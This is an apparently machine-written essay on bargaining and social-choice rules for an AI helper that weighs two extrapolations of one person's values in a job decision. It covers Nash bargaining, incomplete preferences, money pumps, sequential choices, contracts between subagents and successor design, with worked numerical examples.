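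Treutlein discusses a case in which three players must split a gain of 1 and two of them have the same utility function. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the shared goal half of the gain, and Nash's unweighted rule gives it two thirds. Treutlein counts the smaller share against the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because two players hold that goal. In Nadia's case the smaller share counts in the rule's favor, because copying E1 should not increase its influence.

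Nash's bargain at least responds to new delegates in an orderly way. Treutlein describes a stability axiom, due to the economist Terje Lensberg, which requires that if some delegates' utilities are fixed at the agreed level and the others bargain again over what remains, they reach the same result. This axiom, together with scale invariance, Pareto optimality and equal treatment of the players, implies Nash's rule, so a helper can defend the rule without assuming the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

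### Is a single answer a merit?

When a rule gives only one answer, the helper doesn't have to choose arbitrarily among permitted options. But the answer depends on the weights, the disagreement point and the bargaining rule, none of which Nadia's values fully determine. The next table shows the results as E1's weight varies from 0.4 to 0.6, with lotteries available.

| Rule | Good mix | Poor mix |
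|---|---|---|
| Nash, d at the present job | B | A with a chance of 46–54%, otherwise C |
| Nash, d at the worst-case point | B | A with a chance of 40–60%, otherwise C |
| Nash, d at the random dictator point | B, or B with up to a 12% chance of A or C | A with a chance of 40–60%, otherwise C |
| Weighted sum | B | A, C or any lottery between them |

If the mix is good, the helper can be unsure about all these inputs and still know roughly what to do. A poor mix makes the precision of any one answer misleading. The weighted sum switches from the clinic to the research post when E1's weight rises above 0.5, and the two options tie at exactly 0.5.

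The standard arguments for Nash's rule also do not settle which rule to use. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that the rule predicts the outcome when very patient parties take turns making offers, which E1 and E2 do not do. It also describes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the sum of utilities as alternatives. Treutlein favours Nash's rule partly because distant agents who cannot communicate might all arrive at it, but Nadia's helper has no such agents to coordinate with.

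Choosing the weights does not settle which rule to use either. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) notes that weighted versions of Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule already exist, and adds one for the relative utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of utilities after rescaling. It also shows how a tie-break can hide favouritism. Its example is a rule that always picks the tied outcome that is best for the first party, which the paper uses to show that dropping the symmetry axiom is not enough to characterize the weighted version. In Nadia's case, with a poor mix and equal weights, such a tie-break would always give her the research post.

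Still, a rule that gives a single answer has some merit. The helper can fix the weights, the disagreement point and the rule before it sees the job offers, and other people can check them. The helper's own preference for one of the jobs is then less likely to affect the choice. If the rule permits several options and the helper picks one after seeing the list, that preference may determine which job it picks.

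### Leaving the choice to the person

One argument for permitting several options is that being torn between two things differs from finding them equally good. In an example from Bales and colleagues, someone has no preference between going bowling and having a picnic, and then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. If she had found them equally good, she would now have to go bowling. But it seems reasonable for her to still have no preference.

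Suppose that Nadia has only the research post and the clinic to choose from, with equal weights, and the research post then gains a bonus worth 0.05 to each extrapolation. The weighted sum requires her to take the research post. Nash's rule, with d at her present job, raises the research post's chance only from 50 to about 51 per cent, but a helper who acts on the most probable prize would have to choose it too. Under dominance and E-admissibility, she may still choose either.

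In *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Nakada and Nakamura (2025) question one of the conditions behind Nash's rule because of the same pattern. They imagine a choice between an equal outcome with low utilities and an unequal one with a high total, where neither is clearly better. If a new equal outcome gives everyone more than the old equal one, it should replace the old one, but the unequal outcome can still be permitted. If the first two outcomes tied, no rule that maximizes a single number can give this result.

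Nakada and Nakamura therefore propose rules that may permit several options. One uses a range of weights and excludes an option only if some alternative has a larger weighted product at every weight in the range. With a single weight, this is the ordinary Nash rule. With every possible weight, it permits every option unless some alternative is better for everyone. Another rule ignores differences in the product below a set threshold, unless an alternative is better for everyone. This rule would suit a helper that does not trust small differences in its measurements.

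If d is Nadia's present job and E1's weight ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the first of these rules permits only the mix when the mix is good. When the mix is poor, the rule permits lotteries with a 46 to 54 per cent chance of the research post. If all averages count, lotteries are available and every delegate gains, everything the rule permits is also E-admissible. The rule narrows the E-admissible set without the common unit that limiting α would require.

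A longer list of permitted options is useful only if somebody can choose well from it. Nadia may have preferences about her daily life that neither extrapolation captures, and she can act on them without setting aside her developed values. If she is available before the offers expire, the helper should show her the permitted jobs and let her decide. Otherwise the helper has to choose, and permitting several options gives Nadia no more say.

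### Bargaining within the permitted set

The helper could combine the approaches by first finding the permitted options and then bargaining among them. Evren points out that in many models of choice, a person first removes the dominated options and then applies a secondary criterion. Levi similarly applies a security test after E-admissibility, and a Nash bargain could replace that test without requiring a common scale.

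If d stays fixed, removing dominated options first never changes the bargain, because the bargain is never dominated. Applying E-admissibility first also makes no difference when lotteries are available and all averages count. The order matters when the mix is poor and lotteries are unavailable. Bargaining over all the options then selects the mix, but applying E-admissibility first removes it and leaves only A and C. If d is the present job, the helper must then discard both. If d is the worst-case point, both have a product of 0, so bargaining cannot choose between them and the helper would have to ask Nadia or follow the delegate with more weight.

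The bargain may work better as a default, which the helper carries out only if the deadline arrives before Nadia has chosen among the permitted options. Nakada and Nakamura prove that each rule they propose has some fixed set of weights whose Nash bargain it permits on every menu, so a default that uses those weights is always a permitted option.

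## Applying the rules to a series of choices

So far, Nadia's helper has had one list of offers and one deadline. When offers arrive one after another, the helper can use a rule to give defensible advice about each one and still lead Nadia to a job that ranks below her original job under both extrapolations.

Suppose she already holds the research post, A, worth (1, 0). The clinic then offers her C, worth (0, 1). If she moves there, her old employer will offer to take her back on a lower salary. That job, A-minus, is worth (0.9, −0.1), which is 0.1 less than A on each extrapolation. The table shows what happens if the helper applies each rule to one pair of jobs at a time, with equal weights. Only Nash's rule may use lotteries.

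| Rule | Swap A for C? | Swap C for A-minus? | Where Nadia may end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | may | may | A, C or A-minus |
| E-admissibility | may | may | A, C or A-minus |
| Unanimity | no | does not arise | A |
| Nash, d at the job she holds | no | does not arise | A |
| Nash, d at the worst-case point of each pair | coin toss | coin toss | 50% A, 25% C, 25% A-minus |

Dominance allows both swaps because E1 and E2 disagree about each pair. E-admissibility allows them because C is best for E2 in the first pair and A-minus is best for E1 in the second. But C scores at least as well as A only if α, the weight on E1, is 0.5 or less, and A-minus scores at least as well as C only if α is 0.55 or more. No single weight therefore supports both swaps, although each is defensible at some weight.

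Under Nash's rule with the worst-case point, the expected utilities are (0.725, 0.225). A lottery with a 75 per cent chance of A and a 25 per cent chance of C would be worth (0.75, 0.25), which is better for both E1 and E2. The tosses also favour E1, even though the two have equal weights. Nadia ends up in research three times out of four, because E1 gets a second toss whenever it loses the first.

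Keeping d at (0, 0) throughout only lowers the chance of A-minus from 25 to about 23 per cent. More fundamentally, when there is no good compromise, Nash's rule ranks a coin toss above either of its outcomes. If A and C both stayed open, the helper would therefore have to toss again after every toss.

### Money pumps and incomplete preferences

A money pump is a series of trades that costs a person something and gains her nothing. Bales and colleagues describe one that never ends. Applied to Nadia, the helper moves her from research to the clinic, then pays a small fee for better hours there, which both extrapolations want. It may then move her back to research, and from there to the clinic on the old hours, where it pays the fee again.

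In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such cases to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness, which says that for any two options, a person must prefer one or find them equally good. On this view, the helper should replace E1 and E2 with a single ranking.

Bales and colleagues argue that a rational person can lack such a ranking, because being torn between two options, such as bowling and a picnic, is different from finding them equally good. This describes Nadia well. They add that a finite mind could hardly rank infinitely many outcomes, but that matters little for a helper with only a short list to rank.

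They set aside the problem of repeated trades, but mention that committing to a plan or taking past decisions into account might remedy it.

### Jenny's two choices

Deciding one thing at a time can also go wrong when the decisions are unrelated. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense moral theory. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours spending on extinction risk. The common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless and is strongly against killing. The table gives utilitarianism's value first.

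| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, with d at the worst-case point, she tosses a fair coin for each. All four outcomes are then equally likely, and their expected value is (0, 0). She has a one-in-four chance of (−9, −9), where each decision goes against the theory with more at stake in it.

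If she bargains over both decisions together, d is (−10, −10). Letting two die and reducing extinction risk is worth (9, 9), so each theory gains 19 and the product is 361. The two outcomes worth 10 to one theory give the other no gain, so the bargain is the (9, 9) compromise.

Bargaining over each choice separately misses this compromise because, with two options and the worst-case point, Nash's rule depends only on the weights and on which option each theory prefers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious fault. Nobody can model all her decisions at once, so a usable theory should give roughly the same advice when she models only a few of them as it would if she modeled them all.

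They point out that maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem when every theory treats the decisions as separable. For Jenny, spending on extinction risk gains 19 on the first theory and loses 1 on the second, while letting two die gains 19 on the second and loses 1 on the first. But she must use the same scale for both decisions, because rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1 would make both of them ties.

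The calculation uses only utilities and weights, so it also applies to extrapolations. If E1 cared mostly about Nadia's work and E2 mostly about where she lived, two separate tosses could give each extrapolation only the decision it cared less about.

### One bargain over whole plans

Newberry and Ord see a dilemma in how many decisions the moral parliament should consider at once. If it takes decisions singly, a delegate cannot concede a minor matter in return for support on a major one, so the resulting sequence of choices may be worse than another by every delegate's standards. Bargaining once over a complete plan for a person's life would prevent this, but it would be too complex to offer much guidance. They suggest convening the parliament for decisions with well-defined options and more than trivial moral stakes, which leaves some risk of a bad sequence.

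A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* worked through a small case between these extremes. Two theories disagree about two decisions, which are equally likely to arise, but only one will. Winning is worth 2 to each theory on one decision and 1 on the other, and the decision worth 2 is different for each theory. If the theories have equal weight, tossing a coin for whichever decision arises has an expected value of 0.75 for each. A prior agreement that each theory will win the decision worth 2 to it raises that expected value to 1.

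The helper may not need a complete plan to get most of this benefit. When lotteries are available and both delegates gain, the Nash bargain also maximizes some weighted sum, w1u1 + w2u2. In Jenny's joint bargain, the two weights are equal. If she applies equal weights to each decision separately, she funds work on extinction risk because 19 is more than 1, and for the same reason she lets two die. Together, these decisions give the joint compromise.

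Nadia's helper could likewise bargain once over a rough forecast of her future decisions, keep the coefficients, and use them as choices arise. This works only if each extrapolation's utility for a plan is the sum of its utilities for the separate decisions. A poor forecast would give poor coefficients, but the helper would still never go from A to A-minus, because no fixed pair of positive coefficients supports both swaps.

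When the coefficients leave A and C tied, the helper must toss a coin once and abide by the result. In the series of swaps, it would first discard the plan that ends in A-minus, then toss a coin between A and C and stick to the result for Nadia. If it didn't discard that plan, the worst-case point would be (0, −0.1), and the chance of the research post would rise to 55 per cent.

Resolute choice means sticking to a plan that one would not choose if starting now. Gustafsson argues against it, but the case for it is fairly strong here. Once the coin has landed on the clinic, E1 would like to reopen the decision, but Nadia's values haven't changed since the toss, and if E2 had lost, it would have had just as good a claim. Delegates also need to stick to their trades. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion observed that trading largely breaks down when votes happen in a fixed order and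 nobody can enforce contracts. A delegate that has already won its vote has no reason to keep its side of the deal. The helper can hold E1 and E2 to their promises across votes, as it can within a single vote.

### Contracts between delegates

Unanimity protects Nadia from A-minus, but it can make her miss a sure gain. Suppose an improved research post, A-plus, is worth (1.1, 0.1), and the employer will offer it only if she has first moved to the clinic. Both extrapolations prefer A-plus to A, but E1 vetoes the move to the clinic.

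Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that parties in this position will agree by contract to give up their vetoes. In their example, John and David share a pizza and change its topping only when both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but anchovy is John's least favourite topping and David's favourite. They may therefore stay with mushroom because John vetoes anchovy, or stay with anchovy because David vetoes pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, John could promise to accept a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If one kind of offer is more likely than the other, they can make the promises binding only with certain probabilities, chosen to keep the overall chance of ending with anchovy the same. The contract then replaces some chance of mushroom with a chance of pepperoni, which both prefer.

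The same method works for Nadia. Suppose the helper must fix its policy before it knows her first job, which will be A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. She will then get one offer, a move to C if she starts in A or a move to A-plus if she starts in C.

| Final job | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 20% |
| A-plus | none | 20% |

Under the contract, E1 accepts the move from A to C with a probability of one quarter, and E2 always accepts the move from C to A-plus. Each extrapolation gains 0.02. If E1 had given up its veto completely, Nadia would have had an 80 per cent chance of the clinic, and E1 would not have signed.

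Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because the parties will keep contracting until a single utility function describes them all. They admit that the argument has gaps, since the parties plan ahead when they sign but not when they trade, and may disagree about which offers are coming. Neither gap matters much for Nadia, since one helper writes the policy and uses the same forecast for both extrapolations. But the argument does not settle which contract the parties should sign. Wentworth and Lorell call this a bargaining problem, so the helper still needs weights and a disagreement point.

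### Remembering what was given up

In a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the loss comes from the veto, and that a person can avoid it without completing her preferences. His alternative, the Caprice Rule, forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. She may choose freely among the remaining sequences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he disputes the general claim that anyone who does not maximize expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy.

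Under this rule, the helper may not settle on anything that is worse for both extrapolations than a job it has already turned down, so once Nadia has given up A, it must refuse A-minus. It also may not settle on A if it knows that moving to the clinic would lead to A-plus. In that case it may choose the clinic or A-plus, and it needs neither weights nor a common unit to do so.

The rule, applied to Jenny's two decisions together, excludes only the outcome worth (−9, −9). If she has already decided to kill one person, she must spend the money on extinction risk, which brings her to (10, −10). The rule prevents a sequence that is worse than an alternative according to both theories, but she would still need a bargain to reach the compromise.

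One commenter objected that the person must know in advance which trades will be available, and Nadia's helper usually won't. Thornley's answer to a similar worry is that missing an offer nobody foresaw is like failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. Completing one's preferences doesn't always prevent such misses. Suppose one of two equally likely offers will appear, either an improved research post open only to someone at the clinic or an improved clinic post open only to someone in research, and the helper can't foresee either. Whether it commits to research, commits to the clinic or picks at random, Nadia has a 50 per cent chance of missing a job that both extrapolations prefer to the one she has.

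Another objection was that the rule gradually completes the person's preferences, because each job she turns down restricts what she may accept later. Thornley grants this, but says the process might take very long or never finish. For Nadia, the restriction seems harmless. If she gave up A for the clinic, she must refuse A-minus, but if she had always been at the clinic, she may accept it. E1 and E2 are the same in both histories, so the refusal doesn't show that she values the clinic more than A-minus, though an observer might infer that it does. The helper is only avoiding a result that both E1 and E2 would regret, and it was free to keep her at A.

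### When the status quo moves

Using Nadia's current job as the disagreement point also prevents such regrets, since each bargain must leave both extrapolations at least as well off as before. But the disagreement point then changes whenever she changes jobs, and the outcome depends on the order of the offers.

Suppose she starts in the job worth (0.3, 0.3). A university offers her a post worth (0.8, 0.4), a hospital offers one worth (0.4, 0.8), and the good part-time mix is worth (0.7, 0.7).

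| How the offers arrive | Where Nadia ends up |
|---|---|
| University first | university |
| Hospital first | hospital |
| Part-time mix first | part-time mix |
| All together | part-time mix |

The university post is better than her first job for both extrapolations, so she takes it if it comes first. After that, d is (0.8, 0.4), and either of the other jobs would be worse for E1. E1 has a strong bargaining position only because the university's letter came before the hospital's. If the helper decides which letter to open first, it also decides which job she gets.

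The remedy is to keep d where it was at the start. The products of gains are then 0.05 for the university post, 0.05 for the hospital post and 0.16 for the mix, so Nadia moves to the mix whenever it arrives. More generally, if d stays fixed and the helper chooses only among definite jobs that give both delegates more than d, each change must raise the same product, so Nadia can't return to a job she has left or end up with one that both extrapolations rank below an earlier one. This guarantee doesn't hold if the helper can also choose lotteries, as the repeated tosses showed.

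### A parliament that designs its successor

Some decisions also change who will make the later ones. For example, an AI could vote some of its value systems out of its successor, which the workshop participant who described this case called the problem of "ensemble stability". No voting rule the workshops tried could reliably prevent it, so the alternative was a special rule for building successors, which would need a definition without loopholes.

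Nadia's delegates face the same problem if the helper must leave instructions for a successor that will act for her later. The successor can follow E1 alone, worth (1, 0), follow E2 alone, worth (0, 1), or keep both delegates and find compromises worth 0.7 to each. These are the utilities of the research post, the clinic and the good mix, so the earlier results carry over. With equal weights, Nash's rule keeps both delegates. If E1's weight is 0.9 and d is the worst-case point, the successor has a 67 per cent chance of following E1 alone. If future compromises would be worth only 0.4 to each, the bargain is certain to remove one of the delegates.

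Setting d at the existing arrangement would let each delegate veto its own removal, but it would make a badly chosen delegate permanent. For one person, it is better to keep membership off the agenda. The helper chose as delegates the versions of herself that Nadia could reach through changes she approves of, and it should add or remove a delegate only by that standard or because of new evidence about her. This would be harder for a group, because its members might not trust anyone to apply the standard.

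This still leaves a loophole. One reply in the LessWrong discussion compared building such a successor to forming a permanent majority bloc. An ordinary decision, such as taking the research post, can have much the same effect if it puts E2 permanently out of Nadia's reach.

### When to reconvene

Newberry and Ord leave open when a person should convene her parliament and when she should repeal its decisions. Nadia has reason to reconvene hers if she faces a serious new choice or finds evidence that the helper chose the wrong delegates or weights, but not just because a coin toss went against one of the delegates.

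It is harder to know what to do when an earlier decision changes Nadia. Suppose she will face a second choice as important as the first, and the helper will settle it by a lottery with odds equal to the delegates' weights at the time. If the weights stay at one half, the second choice is worth 0.5 to each extrapolation whichever job she takes now. But suppose the research post would raise E1's weight to 0.9 and the clinic would raise E2's to 0.9. Over both choices, the research post is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to E1 and the clinic 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. The gap has grown from 1 to 1.8, although neither job has become better in itself. A participant in the LessWrong discussion mentioned that delegates might insure one another against such losses of influence, but thought this would complicate the model too much.

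The helper can ask whether it would have used different weights at the start if it had known what it knows now. If Nadia finds the archives tedious within a month, that is probably evidence of what she would have concluded on reflection anyway, and the weights should change. If she comes to love them after ten years of doing little else, the job may have produced the preference, so the helper should not treat her contentment as proof that E1 deserved more weight when it accepted the post.

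Even so, a decision made ten years from now should serve the person Nadia is by then. If she can no longer become anyone like E2, continuing to give E2 half the weight would benefit nobody. The helper should extrapolate her values again from that point and use the new delegates' utilities to judge the jobs she once turned down. It should also allow for this when it makes the first bargain. If E2 gives up the clinic now in return for a promise about Nadia's fifties, and the helper expects to have dropped E2 by then, it should treat the promise as worth little to E2.
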